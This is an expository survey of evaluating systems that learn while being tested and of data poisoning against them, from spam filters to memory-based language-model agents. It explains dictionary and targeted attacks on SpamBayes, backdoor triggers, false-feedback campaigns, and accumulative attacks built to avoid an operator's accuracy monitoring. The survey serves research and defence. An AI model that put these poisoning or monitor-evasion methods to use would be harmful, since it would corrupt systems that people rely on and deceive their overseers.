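# Data poisoning and evaluation when a system learns and is tested in one continuous process

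## Systems that learn while they are being tested

A spam filter sorts incoming email into spam and legitimate mail ("ham"). Many filters keep learning after installation. When a user marks a message as spam, or moves one out of the spam folder, the filter recalculates how strongly the words in that message indicate spam, so a slightly different filter classifies the next email. Each message is first a test, because the filter has to classify it before anyone has supplied the correct label, and then a training example. Network monitors that follow changing traffic and language-model agents that learn from their users can work the same way.

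When a system learns while it is being tested, it is harder to measure how well it works, because it changes during the test. It is also harder to protect the system from data poisoning, in which people feed it false examples.

### The loop

Spam research supplies a clear written account of the procedure. Cormack, in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, describes a contest at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) for which nine groups submitted filters. A standard test program ran each filter over four collections of email in order of arrival, and for every message the same steps followed:

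1. A message arrives.
2. The filter predicts. It returns a verdict, spam or ham, and a number for how likely the message is to be spam.
3. The answer arrives. In the simplest version of the contest, a simulated user gives the filter the correct label at once.
4. The test program compares the verdict with the label and records the result.
5. The filter updates itself on the labelled message, and the program presents the next one.

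The stream is the ordered sequence of messages. Averaging the results of step 4 over the stream gives the test-then-train score, also called prequential evaluation or online accuracy. Haug et al. (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, describe this as the most common evaluation strategy in practice. Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, tested eleven variants of six open-source filters this way on 49,086 messages that one person had received between August 2003 and March 2004. They concluded that filters of this type can remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate mail. Each percentage combines the results of many successive versions of a filter, so neither describes the performance of any single version.

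Step 3 is the least realistic part of the loop. People read their mail in batches, so Cormack's contest had a second variant in which the label reached the filter only after a delay, on average 500 to 1,000 messages depending on the collection. With a few exceptions, the filters did worse. Real users also under-report a filter's errors, as Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007) points out. Cormack decided against simulating this, reasoning that withholding some labels would amount to using less training data. That is right if the missing labels are a random selection, but doubtful when users report some kinds of error more readily than others. A filter that treated unreported verdicts as correct would also be training on its own mistakes. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) warns that a lack of complaints is not sufficient evidence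 of a correct verdict.

When labels take money or effort to obtain, the loop has an extra step. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes a version in which the system makes a prediction, decides whether the true label is worth requesting, and updates only if it requests the label.

### Interleaved learning and its neighbours

Most machine learning separates training from testing. Developers train a model, freeze its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), test the frozen copy and then release it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes large language models this way. Companies update these models in discrete steps, and between updates testers and users deal with the same fixed model. A snapshot is a copy of a system frozen at one moment, and a held-out test uses examples from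 which the system never learns. Security research relies on the same division. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by whether they occur during training or deployment.

Learning is interleaved when a system is tested on data and then updated with the same data, with no separate training and deployment phases. *Automated Machine Learning Techniques for Data Streams* (2021) contrasts test-then-train evaluation, which uses every sample for both testing and training, with holdout evaluation, which never trains on the held-out samples. Continual learning is a broader term for any learning from data that arrive over time and may change, without retraining from scratch. Researchers can test a continual learner with either method.

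Periodic retraining resembles continuous learning, but the system does not change between updates. An organisation might collect a week's email, retrain its spam filter on Sunday night and install the result on Monday, which lets it test each new version first and refuse to install it. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), written when he led Google's anti-abuse research, Bursztein recommends such a test, using a curated set of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must get right before launch. The difference between periodic and continuous learning is partly a matter of degree. *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020) uses a compromise in which the system classifies a whole chunk of examples and then trains on that chunk. Chunks of one example give the continuously learning spam filter's loop, while chunks of a week come close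 to the Sunday retraining. The remaining difference is whether anyone tests the new version on separate data before it replaces the old one.

Much research on continual learning divides the stream into tasks, each with its own held-out test. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023), a paper on poisoning such systems, places this setting between online and offline learning, since the tasks arrive in order but the model trains offline on each one. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (Filat, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tests how the choice of division affects results. It divides the same 40 weeks of network traffic from a Czech internet provider into windows of 9, 30 or 44 days, using 80% of each window for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. With the same forecasting model and training budget, both the measured error and the measured loss of earlier skill changed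 substantially with the window length. An interleaved score doesn't require dividing the stream into tasks, but reporting that score by month divides the stream again.

A chatbot that searches a collection of documents, answers and stores nothing has not learned, and the next user meets the same system. For poisoning, it is more useful to distinguish systems by whether they store anything than by whether their weights change. A false note that an agent saves today and reads next month alters its later behaviour even though its weights stay the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses a narrower definition of learning that also excludes chat memory. One reason it gives is that recalling a user's name does not change the weights. It also points to a real difference in repair, since an operator can delete a harmful document but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from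 a network.

### What an update changes

Weights are therefore only one of the places where a system can store what it learns. A language-model agent can also save memories, such as notes on past sessions that it searches when a similar case comes up. It can revise its instructions, such as a file of rules that it reads before each job, and it can write tools, which are small programs that it calls again later. Lourenço, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Streaming Continual Learning via In-Context Large Tabular Models*, propose leaving the weights unchanged. Their method compresses a data stream into a compact summary and gives it to a model already trained on tables, so all further learning consists of choosing which examples the model reads. They report that a similar system they built earlier consistently beat established stream-learning methods on standard benchmarks.

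A system needs to keep learning because of drift, a genuine change over time in the data or in the right answers. In Cormack's contest, for example, the organisers went back to the same two users for fresh mail and found that one user's spam had grown by about half since 2003–2004 and the other's had tripled in a year.

New learning can destroy old abilities, which is called forgetting. It can be severe in neural networks, where many skills share the same weights. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) cites results from TRACE, a benchmark that fine-tunes language models on one task after another, in which the models lost general ability and became worse at following instructions. What a model has learned about refusing harmful requests is stored in those same weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, so forgetting can erode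 that too. Decision trees can also forget. According to Lourenço and colleagues, a tree that grows a new branch resets its counts there, and classes missing from the recent data drop out of its later decisions.

Researchers call the retention of old knowledge stability and the capacity to take in new knowledge plasticity. Some methods make the trade between them explicit. One family that Liu and Ditzler study trains the network to minimise

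loss on the new data + λ × Σ (importance of weight *i*) × (change in weight *i*)²

where importance reflects how much earlier tasks depended on that weight. A large λ holds the important weights near their old values and slows new learning; a small λ lets them move and risks forgetting. Another remedy is replay, which trains the system again on stored or generated examples of old tasks. In the replay method that Liu and Ditzler test, the tenth task typically receives a tenth of the emphasis in training, and generated examples of the earlier nine receive the rest.

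Lourenço and colleagues observe that researchers who study data streams prioritize fast adaptation and tend to neglect forgetting, while those who study continual learning prioritize retention and often ignore time limits. This trade-off also affects security, because a system that learns quickly from true examples has no built-in mechanism for learning more slowly from false ones.

### Data poisoning

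Data poisoning means changing or adding training data in order to change what a system learns. Some attackers want to ruin overall accuracy, which NIST calls an availability attack. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, built one against SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter. SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of

*s* / (*s* + *h*)

where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of ham messages that do. It then pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value and combines the most telling words into a verdict of ham, unsure or spam. The attacker sends emails stuffed with a dictionary's worth of ordinary words. The victim labels them spam, quite correctly, and the ordinary words become suspect. Take a word that appears in 10 of 1,000 ham messages and in none of 1,000 spam messages, so that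 its raw score is 0. Ten attack emails that contain the word raise the score to about 0.5, and a hundred raise it to 0.9.

Nelson and colleagues found that 101 attack emails, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, made the spam filter misclassify so much legitimate email that most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the emails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail combined.

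A targeted attack aims at one chosen input. Suppose a contractor wants to keep a rival's bid out of a customer's inbox. He sends the customer spam containing words the bid will probably use, such as the rival's product and staff names. Nelson and colleagues added 300 such emails to a 5,000-message inbox. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the attack changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. In both experiments, they trained the filter on a poisoned batch and tested it afterwards. They assumed the filter would be retrained periodically, perhaps weekly, and did not test one that updates after every message.

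A backdoor is a stealthier attack, in which the system learns a response that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. In the first published case, which NIST recounts, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and gave those images a false label. The classifier then assigned that label to any image with the patch. Liu and Ditzler describe later work in which attackers planted triggers while a system was learning a new task and so corrupted its answers on an old one. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. In an interleaved system this requirement may be easy to meet, since the same inputs are used for classification and training.

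How much damage these attacks do depends on what the attacker knows. NIST uses the terms white-box for full knowledge of the model and its training data, black-box for little or none, and gray-box for anything between. Keeping the training data secret gives limited protection. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that an attacker can collect a substitute set from the same source. An attacker's knowledge goes out of date as a system keeps changing, but Liu and Ditzler, summarizing earlier work on online learning, write that poison fitted to the model's current state can reduce accuracy more than attacks on offline training do.

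The attack also depends on what data the attacker can access. Adding data requires less access than altering data that others supply, which the attacker must reach on its way into training. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can send emails with any text in the body, but he cannot write arbitrary headers, edit anyone else's mail or stop the victim from labelling his messages as spam. Liu and Ditzler compare adding data with altering it. In their simpler attack, the adversary adds examples from an old task with wrong labels. In the subtler one, he makes tiny changes to current examples and leaves their labels correct, choosing changes that push the weights in nearly the same direction as the wrong labels would have. They found the altered examples harder to detect.

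Attackers have also manipulated the feedback a system learns from. Bursztein reports that spammers flagged masses of spam as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Some attacks don't require changing any labels. Industrial plant operators often retrain their attack detectors on recent sensor readings to keep up with drift in the plant. NIST describes how an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during this retraining, so that the detector later classifies a real attack as normal operation.

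The final score is hard to interpret because each result comes from a slightly different version of the system, and a poisoned message can count in the average before it changes the filter. It is also not obvious from the set-up alone whether a filter that learns from every message is easier to corrupt than one retrained once a week. Alternating between testing and training gives an attacker many chances to submit data and often a quick view of the effect, but honest data keep arriving after the attacker stops and may undo the damage.

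## What a score measures when every test example is also a lesson

The test-then-train score began in statistics as a way of judging forecasters. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, called the approach prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". His lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, describe the same loop as in the spam contest, with a forecaster in place of the filter. The forecaster may use everything that has already happened, but with "no peeping" at the value to be forecast. At the end, an assessor compares the whole sequence of forecasts with the outcomes.

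Cross-validation, the usual way to get more tests out of a small data set, splits the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. Messages in different parts are therefore used to predict each other. In the prequential loop, only earlier messages are used to predict later ones. *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a conference tutorial, gives this as a reason to consider the loop's results more reliable.

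Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, add the weak prequential principle, which says that any measure of a forecaster's success should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed, not on the strategy behind the forecasts. Some forecasters, such as a meteorologist who gives a chance of rain each morning, may have no strategy that anyone could write down. Calibration meets the condition because it compares the average stated chance of rain with how often it rained. A measure would violate it by using what the meteorologist would have said about the tenth day without seeing the first nine, since nobody issued that forecast. Dawid adds that how a system might have behaved on some other sequence should not count either.

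An error rate on a stream of email satisfies the principle and is a fair record of what the filter did. But the owner of a filter under attack often wants to know how it would treat mail that has not arrived, which the principle leaves out. For example, a backdoor does not raise the error rate if its trigger never arrives.

### Three ways to average the errors

Let *e*ᵢ be 1 if the system gets example *i* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, compare three averages:

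cumulative error = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ᵢ) / *i*

window error = (sum of the last *w* values of *e*) / *w*

fading error = (*e*ᵢ + α*e*ᵢ₋₁ + α²*e*ᵢ₋₂ + …) / (1 + α + α² + …)

Both sums in the fading error include every example so far. The fading factor α is slightly below 1, such as 0.999, and each new example multiplies the weight of all older ones by α. A program can update the fading error using two running totals, but a window requires it to store every result inside the window.

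Suppose a new filter makes 50 errors in its first 100 predictions and 10 in the next 100. Three correct ways of summarizing these results give different error rates. The cumulative error is 60/200, or 30%. The error over the last 100 predictions is 10%. The fading error with α = 0.99 is about 21% if the errors are spread evenly through each hundred.

If the mail was equally hard throughout, the filter has learned, and 10% is the best estimate of its error rate on the next message. The estimate is rough, because chance alone can move a result based on 100 predictions by about six points either way. A filter that learned nothing could also produce the same figures if the second hundred messages happened to be easier.

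Gama and colleagues prove that the choice of average stops mattering if the data are stationary and the learner is consistent. Stationary data are independent draws from a source that never changes. A consistent learner, given enough such data, has an error rate that comes arbitrarily close, with high probability, to the Bayes error, the lowest rate any classifier could reach on that source. (The Bayes error is above zero if identical inputs sometimes carry different labels.) Under these conditions, the cumulative error, the window error and the error on a large held-out test all converge to the Bayes error, and the fading error does so approximately.

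If the error rate settles down, the early versions' extra mistakes add less and less to the cumulative error rate. A hundred extra mistakes add ten percentage points after 1,000 predictions and a tenth of a point after 100,000. Until their effect becomes negligible, the cumulative rate overstates the current version's error rate. Measuring errors over a window of recent predictions removes the early mistakes sooner, but random variation never averages out. The paper estimates that this leaves an uncertainty of about three percentage points for a window of 1,000 predictions and about one point for a window of 10,000.

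The theorem covers the unusual case of a stream without drift. Under drift the Bayes error can change, so there may be no fixed value to converge to. Gama and colleagues tested error estimates under drift on four artificial streams, each with one abrupt change, using two versions of a decision-tree learner. They fed the estimates to an alarm that goes off when the average error rises. With the cumulative error, in which a long good record hides a recent failure, the alarm missed the change in seven of the eight combinations and took nearly 20,000 examples on average in the eighth. With a fading factor of 0.997, it went off in all eight, after average delays of between 486 and 3,632 examples.

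### A procedure on one history

The terms in these averages come from successive versions of the system, so the score describes how a learning procedure performed on one history. It describes a single model only in the limit where the versions stop differing.

Two filters can end up identical and still have different cumulative errors. Suppose both count how often each word occurs in spam and in ham, as SpamBayes does. Filter A updates its counts after every message, while filter B saves its labelled mail and updates after every hundredth message. B produces the record above, 50 errors and then 10. A makes 20 errors and then 8, because it benefits from each label immediately. After message 200 and B's second update, both have counted the same words in the same 200 messages, so their tables are identical and they would classify any future email the same way. A held-out test would give them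 the same score, but A's cumulative error is 14% and B's is 30%.

B's owner had to put up with 32 more mistakes, but that difference reflects how quickly the procedure made use of its labels. Someone who installs a copy of either filter today gets the same product. Two filters can also have the same score but differ in quality. A filter that made 10 errors and then 50 would have the same 30% error rate as B but be in a much worse state.

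Something close to this turns up in real experiments. Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers on a stream that introduced 100 classes in 20 successive tasks. After every small batch of ten new images they measured accuracy on held-out images from the tasks seen so far, and averaged those results over the whole run. This is average anytime accuracy:

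anytime accuracy = average over all steps *j* of (average accuracy of version *j* on the tasks seen so far)

Plain replay finished with 28.2% on the final test. SCR, a variant with a different training objective and classifier, finished with 28.3%. Their anytime accuracies were 36.6% and 42.1%. With plain replay, accuracy on the previous task dropped sharply whenever a new task began, and the average recorded those dips even though the two methods ended level. (Both averages exceed the final figures partly because the early versions had fewer classes to choose between.)

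These two learners had the same final accuracy but differed internally. Anytime accuracy also differs from a test-then-train score because the learner never trains on the test images. It separates the state of each version from the difficulty of the examples that come next, which a test-then-train score mixes together. However, it requires someone to set aside a labelled test set and, when the data drift over time, keep it up to date.

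Relying on one history also makes comparisons look more certain than they are. In *Efficient Online Evaluation of Big Data Stream Classifiers*, Bifet, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015) compared pairs of random forests (collections of randomised decision trees) that differed only in their random seed, so there was no real difference to find. They used McNemar's test, a standard statistical test based on the examples that exactly one of two classifiers gets wrong. In their test-then-train runs, the result was significant in 42% to 80% of cases, depending on how they distributed the examples, when it should have been significant in about 5%. On a long stream, even a trivial gap between two runs becomes statistically significant. Gama and colleagues had recommended the same test with a window or a fading factor, and had noticed that different fading factors gave different results.

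Bifet and colleagues propose running ten copies of the learner in parallel. In one version of the scheme, each arriving example tests one copy chosen at random and trains the other nine. Statistical tests comparing the ten pairs of results found a false difference in only 9% to 19% of cases. The ten copies show how much the results vary by chance in training, but because they all follow a single stream, they cannot show how the procedure would have performed on a different stream.

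### When the label arrives late

So far, each label has arrived before the next example. When labels arrive later, as in the delayed version of Cormack's spam contest, the system can keep learning from other examples in the meantime, and its prediction may change. The evaluator then has to decide which prediction to score.

Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet, in *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, distinguish the initial prediction, made when the example arrives, from the final prediction, made just before its label arrives. The test-then-train score uses the final prediction. Between the two, they generate new predictions with the current version of the model and combine the results into an intermediate score, a weighted average that can favour early predictions. The right weights depend on the use. Every update to the expected arrival times on a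 bus-stop display matters about equally, but a bankruptcy forecast is of little use if it comes just before the bankruptcy.

One experiment used the Electricity dataset, a standard benchmark in which the task is to predict whether a power price will rise or fall, in this case at least 24 hours ahead. The competitors included a "no change" predictor, which ignores the inputs and repeats the last label it has seen.

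| Predictor | Accuracy of initial prediction | Accuracy of final prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.8% | 85.4% |
| Always the commonest label | 57.5% | 57.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 71.6% |
| Adaptive random forest | 57.0% | 68.3% |

Of the seven methods tested, the one with the best test-then-train score has learned nothing about electricity. It predicts that the next label will match the one that just arrived, which is usually right because price movements come in runs. A day ahead, when a prediction would be useful, this method is no better than a coin toss. On five of the six streams in the study, the method with the best initial accuracy did not have the best final accuracy.

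The weakness of this benchmark was already known. Grzenda and colleagues took the no-change predictor from a 2013 paper by Bifet and others, *Pitfalls in benchmarking data stream classification and how to avoid them*, which also introduced a corrected score called kappa plus. Kappa plus rescales accuracy so that a perfect classifier gets 1 and the no-change predictor gets 0. On the final predictions in the table, nearest neighbours would get about −0.9 despite its 71.6% accuracy, because copying the previous label is more accurate.

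### High scores from a classifier that never looks

The same problem occurs in image recognition, on a larger scale. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) studied a stream of about 460,000 landmark photographs in the order in which people had uploaded them to Wikimedia Commons. The photographs fall into 10,788 classes, so random guessing would be right about once in 10,000 tries. Their "blind" classifier never receives the image. It predicts the most common label among the last few examples. On this stream it was most accurate, at 50%, when it used only the previous example's label. About half of the photographs therefore show the same landmark as the one before, as one would expect if people upload their holiday pictures in batches.

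They then built a learner, OverAdapt, to exploit these runs. It starts from a network trained on a huge collection of Instagram images and trains only the last layer, always on the newest photographs. Its online accuracy was 82%, more than 30 points higher than the best earlier method they tried. When they tested the final version on unseen photographs from the whole period of the stream, it got 5% right. A network trained on a random sample of everything seen so far had an online accuracy of only 34%, but got 42% right on the same test.

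If the labels really do arrive immediately, a server that used OverAdapt would have labelled 82% of that stream correctly. But the 82% is badly wrong as a measure of how well the system recognises landmarks, or of how it would do with photographs in another order.

Hammoud and colleagues propose near-future accuracy as a replacement. After learning from the example at time *t*, the system has to classify the one at *t* + 1 + *S* rather than the one at *t* + 1. They choose *S* by experiment, as the smallest shift at which the blind classifier does no better than chance. It was 256 photographs for the landmarks and 16,384 for a second stream, in which the system has to place 39 million Flickr images on a map. Under the new measure, the methods that train on the newest landmark photographs lost about 70 points, the ones that train on a random sample of the past scored about the same as before,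 and the ranking reversed. The best result on the landmarks was 38%, from a method first designed for offline learning, even though the rules in that comparison allowed ten updates per batch.

Like the 24-hour wait in the electricity data, the shift makes the most recent label too old to copy, though it has its own limits.

The world can change over a gap of 16,384 images, so part of any loss of accuracy across the gap may come from that change, and a system that follows the latest conditions closely gets no credit for doing so. The smallest workable gap is chosen for this reason, but some streams may have no gap that is long enough to break up the runs and short enough to keep the conditions the same.

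The blind classifier also detects only one kind of shortcut, the repetition of recent labels. If prices rose every morning and fell every night, a predictor that had learned only the time of day could pass the blind test and still score well at any shift. The electricity data show signs of such cycles. Nearest neighbours did worse partway through the wait than at the start, which Grzenda and colleagues attribute to periodic changes in the data. Near-future accuracy is also still an average over many versions of the system on one history, so it can't replace a separate test of what the system remembers.

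That separate test can change a ranking even when nobody has built a learner to cheat. In *Lifelong Wandering* (Lunayach, Smith and Kira, 2022), a simulated agent moves through four indoor environments and names the objects it sees, with no separate training and evaluation phases. A method that tracks where and when the agent saw things had the highest online accuracy, 73.3%, but its accuracy on earlier examples later fell by 31.1 points. A simpler method, which averages all the labelled views of a class, scored 69.2% online and lost 5.9 points on earlier examples. The reported spread of the results is larger than the four-point lead but far smaller than the difference in forgetting.

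Lunayach and colleagues read this as a trade-off between performing well now and remembering. Hammoud and colleagues suspect that much of the supposed trade-off comes from the measure, because once they removed the advantage of copying, the methods that remembered well also adapted well. Their argument is convincing for the streams they tested. It may well apply to the wandering agent too, because its successive frames often show the same surroundings, but nobody has rescored that experiment with a shift.

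### Agents that build up memory during the test

Researchers have since applied the stream format to language-model agents. In these tests, the weights usually stay fixed and the agent's memory changes from one task to the next. The benchmarks differ enough in what they count that an "average success rate" is not comparable between them.

The test-time learning part of *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) separates learning from testing. The agent first works through a sequence of labelled examples, in what the authors call an acquisition phase. They acknowledge that this simplifies the fully online loop, and say they did it to keep the evaluation stable. The evaluation therefore resembles a held-out test of the memory's final contents.

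StreamBench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that improve through feedback, is closer to a continuous process of learning and testing. *From Player to Master* (2026) uses it in 32 short episodes, each with five consecutive tasks about the same database or Python library. Giving the agent its full history brought only marginal gains over no memory, and having a language model rewrite the memory after each task, without special training, brought none. The paper's own system, which was trained to update memory, did best. Five tasks give an agent little chance to benefit from experience, so the result is better evidence about early learning than about an agent that has been at work for months.

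In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) turned ten existing datasets into longer streams and compared more than ten kinds of memory, using Gemini 2.5 and Claude models. For each task, the agent searches its memory, answers, learns whether it was right, and stores the experience. Every method received each dataset's tasks in the same order, so the comparison is fair for that order, but a different order might give a different result.

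One experiment tested whether task order affects scores by running household tasks and simulated science experiments from easy to hard and then from hard to easy. ExpRAG, which looks up similar past experiences, succeeded on 57% of tasks in the easy-to-hard run and 69% in the hard-to-easy run. ReMem, which also prunes and reorganises its memory as it works, went from 77% to 81%. A third method, which simply keeps recent experiences, went from 57% to 60%. Someone who saw only the easy-to-hard run would therefore conclude that ExpRAG and the third method were equal, though ExpRAG led by nine points in the other run.

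Wei and colleagues suggest that lessons from hard tasks transfer better to easy ones than the other way round. Two task orders are weak evidence for that, since ExpRAG's gain on the science tasks, from 37% to 51%, amounts to about 13 of 90 tasks. But they are enough to show that the order can change the conclusion. The paper also plots cumulative success along each stream, with the warning that a single curve means little by itself. A rise may come from a better memory or from a run of easier tasks, as with the filter whose errors fell from 50 to 10.

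Repeating the test tasks also makes a score harder to interpret. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent every task five times, carries its memory forward, and reports average success over all the attempts. On 134 household tasks with GPT-5-mini, the paper's system, StepLearn, reached 84.0%, while the same model without memory reached 21.6%. Four-fifths of the attempts behind StepLearn's score were at tasks the agent had tried before. An agent that solved 21.6% of the tasks on its first attempt and all of them on the other four would average 84.3% without carrying anything over from one task to another. That is an extreme case, and the paper reports that StepLearn already led its rivals on first attempts in most settings, but the average alone could not have shown this.

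StepLearn also applies Dawid's ban on peeping to individual memories. When the agent draws a rule from an event, it may use the rule immediately, but only for the rest of that attempt. To enter permanent memory, the rule must pass a small held-out test, run while the system keeps learning, in which it predicts what certain actions will do in later attempts. The program fixes each prediction before the action, hides the rule from the agent during the trial, and ignores evidence from the attempts that produced the rule. The rule passes once it has made enough correct predictions and a high enough share of its predictions are correct.

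*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) handles repetition through its scoring. It takes tasks that share an environment, such as one code repository, and presents each once, in random order. The agent may make several rounds of attempts at a task and learn from them, but only the first round counts, before it has adapted to that task. The paper compares this agent with one that keeps nothing from one task to the next, so any gain has to come from earlier, different tasks. Shuffling also breaks up runs of similar tasks that would reward copying. But it removes real drift too, so the test provides little evidence about an agent whose work changes from one season to the next.

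The most useful baseline to include is an agent that learns nothing. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested coding agents on 27 randomly ordered streams of repair tasks, using the same streams for every method so that a lucky order helped all of them alike. Agents that filed each learned skill under the type of task it came from beat agents with one common memory by an average of 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, and beat agents that never updated their memory by 0.055. Even without attacks or false feedback, the common memory therefore did slightly worse than no learning, by 0.008, because instructions learned on one type of task interfered with work on others.

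## How one poisoned example changes both the system and its score

Suppose a spammer controls some of the accounts whose reports train a shared email filter. An advertisement for pills arrives at one of them, the filter correctly classifies it as spam, and the spammer reports it as ham (legitimate mail). The test program records an error, and the filter then learns from the false label. If the word "pills" had appeared in 10 of 1,000 spam messages and in none of 1,000 ham messages, that report lowers its raw SpamBayes score from 1 to about 0.91. After ten such reports the score is about 0.5, and the word no longer counts as evidence of spam. Once the filter starts letting the advertisements through, the test program records those decisions as correct, because they match the false labels.

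An operator who suspected a fault would normally check the filter's score, but the poison has altered the score too.

### Three scores

The visible score is the system's accuracy on the whole contaminated stream, measured against the labels it received. The genuine score is its accuracy on the genuine examples alone. The clean-run score is the accuracy it would have had on those same examples without the attack. The harm done by the attack is the clean-run score minus the genuine score. Operators see only the visible score. They would need to know which examples are false to compute the genuine score, and they can't observe the clean-run score because the attack did happen.

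In the following hypothetical case, two systems each receive 1,000 examples, 100 of which have false labels. One system learns the false labels, while the other resists them. Without the poisoned examples, each would have classified 91% of the genuine examples correctly.

| | Absorbs the poison | Resists the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine examples right | 756 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| False labels matched | 95 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
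| Visible score | 85.1% | 81.0% |
| Genuine score | 84% | 90% |
| Clean-run score | 91% | 91% |

An operator who compared the two systems by their visible scores would keep the poisoned one, even though the attack lowered its real accuracy by seven points and the other system's by one.

If *p* is the share of false examples, *g* the genuine score and *b* the share of false labels that the system matches, then

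visible score = (1 − *p*) × *g* + *p* × *b*

The visible score therefore differs from the genuine score by *p* × (*b* − *g*), which is never more than *p*. With 10% poison, the difference can be serious. In the example, the absorbing system would look better even if its genuine score were 80%. With 1% poison, the visible score is always within one point of the genuine score. A small amount of poison can still lower the genuine score by far more than one point, but then the visible score falls too. Without a score from a clean run, the operator can't tell whether poison, drift or a stretch of harder mail caused the fall.

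The ranking reverses because one system learns the false labels and the other does not. Attacks with correct labels affect the score differently. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the victim correctly labels the attack emails as spam, and a filter will probably catch most of them. If the 100 poisoned examples were such emails and both systems caught them all, the visible scores would be 85.6% and 91.0%, which are both too high but in the right order.

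Researchers can compute the genuine score because they plant the poison themselves. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) use it to define the attacker's goal, which is to maximise the learner's total loss over the stream, excluding the poisoned positions. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, by Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), similarly models a restaurant app that processes fake reviews exactly as it processes real ones, but the attack succeeds only if the app picks the attacker's restaurant in nearly all of its genuine rounds. To get the clean-run score, researchers have to run the system again on the same genuine examples without the poison. They should repeat both runs, since Bifet and colleagues' twin forests showed how easily chance differences in training can be mistaken for real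 ones.

### Preparing a model for one bad batch

A visible score can also be accurate and still give too little warning. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, assume an operator who watches accuracy and halts training when it drops. An attacker who makes every batch as harmful as possible causes a gradual decline, which leaves time to intervene. Their accumulative attack first prepares the model while keeping accuracy within a tolerance, then does most of the damage with one later batch, the trigger batch. (Unlike a backdoor's trigger, this one is a batch of training data.)

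The method relies on how a network learns. An update moves the weights a small step, of size β, against the gradient of the loss on the new batch. To a first approximation, the loss on separate validation data then changes by

−β × (validation gradient · batch gradient)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. For a trained model they usually do, so learning from one batch also helps on other data. The attacker wants the product to be strongly negative, so that learning from the trigger batch undoes earlier learning.

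An ordinary poisoner can change only the batch, but Pang and colleagues also change the weights indirectly, through earlier batches. They slightly alter the pixels of each preparatory image without changing its label. They choose alterations whose gradient points partly in the direction of normal learning, which maintains accuracy, and partly in the direction that makes the product more negative. The attacker needs to know the model's current weights throughout.

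The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. After 40 passes over clean data, the classifier was 83.4% accurate. A poisoned trigger batch alone, with each pixel altered by up to a tenth of its range, lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. With a preparatory phase, during which the attacker also kept refining the trigger batch, accuracy first slipped to 81.2% and then fell to 70.1% in a single update. Even an unaltered batch lowered the prepared model's accuracy by 4.0 points, though it raised the original model's by 0.7.

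The paper's best-known result is a much larger fall, from 82.1% to 27.7% in one step. It comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute updates to a shared model and send those updates instead of their data. The attacker in this simulation alters the updates directly, within a size limit, and doesn't have to find images that would produce them. The falls of 3 to 12 points are the relevant ones for a system that learns from incoming examples.

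The percentage of data that is poisoned depends on how much of the training history is counted. In an example from Pang and colleagues, the attacker alters every image for two passes after 40 clean ones. That is 100% of the recent stream but less than 5% of everything the model has learned from. In a separate test on streamed images, altering 10% of each preparatory batch still produced a fall of 6.2 points, compared with 12.0 when they altered the whole batch.

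In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack and got a larger drop in accuracy, but their preparatory phase was much easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 75.7% during that phase, which an operator watching accuracy would have noticed, and then to 50.4% after the trigger batch. A model that continued on clean data ended at 84.4%. The difference from the earlier result is likely due in part to the stopping rule. Pang and colleagues stopped preparing when accuracy went below a floor of about 80%, whereas Zhu and colleagues released the trigger batch when the training loss passed a threshold. A survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), still describes the preparatory phase as causing no immediate loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues reproduced the amplification, but keeping the preparation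 secret depends on the attacker knowing what the operator monitors and stopping in time.

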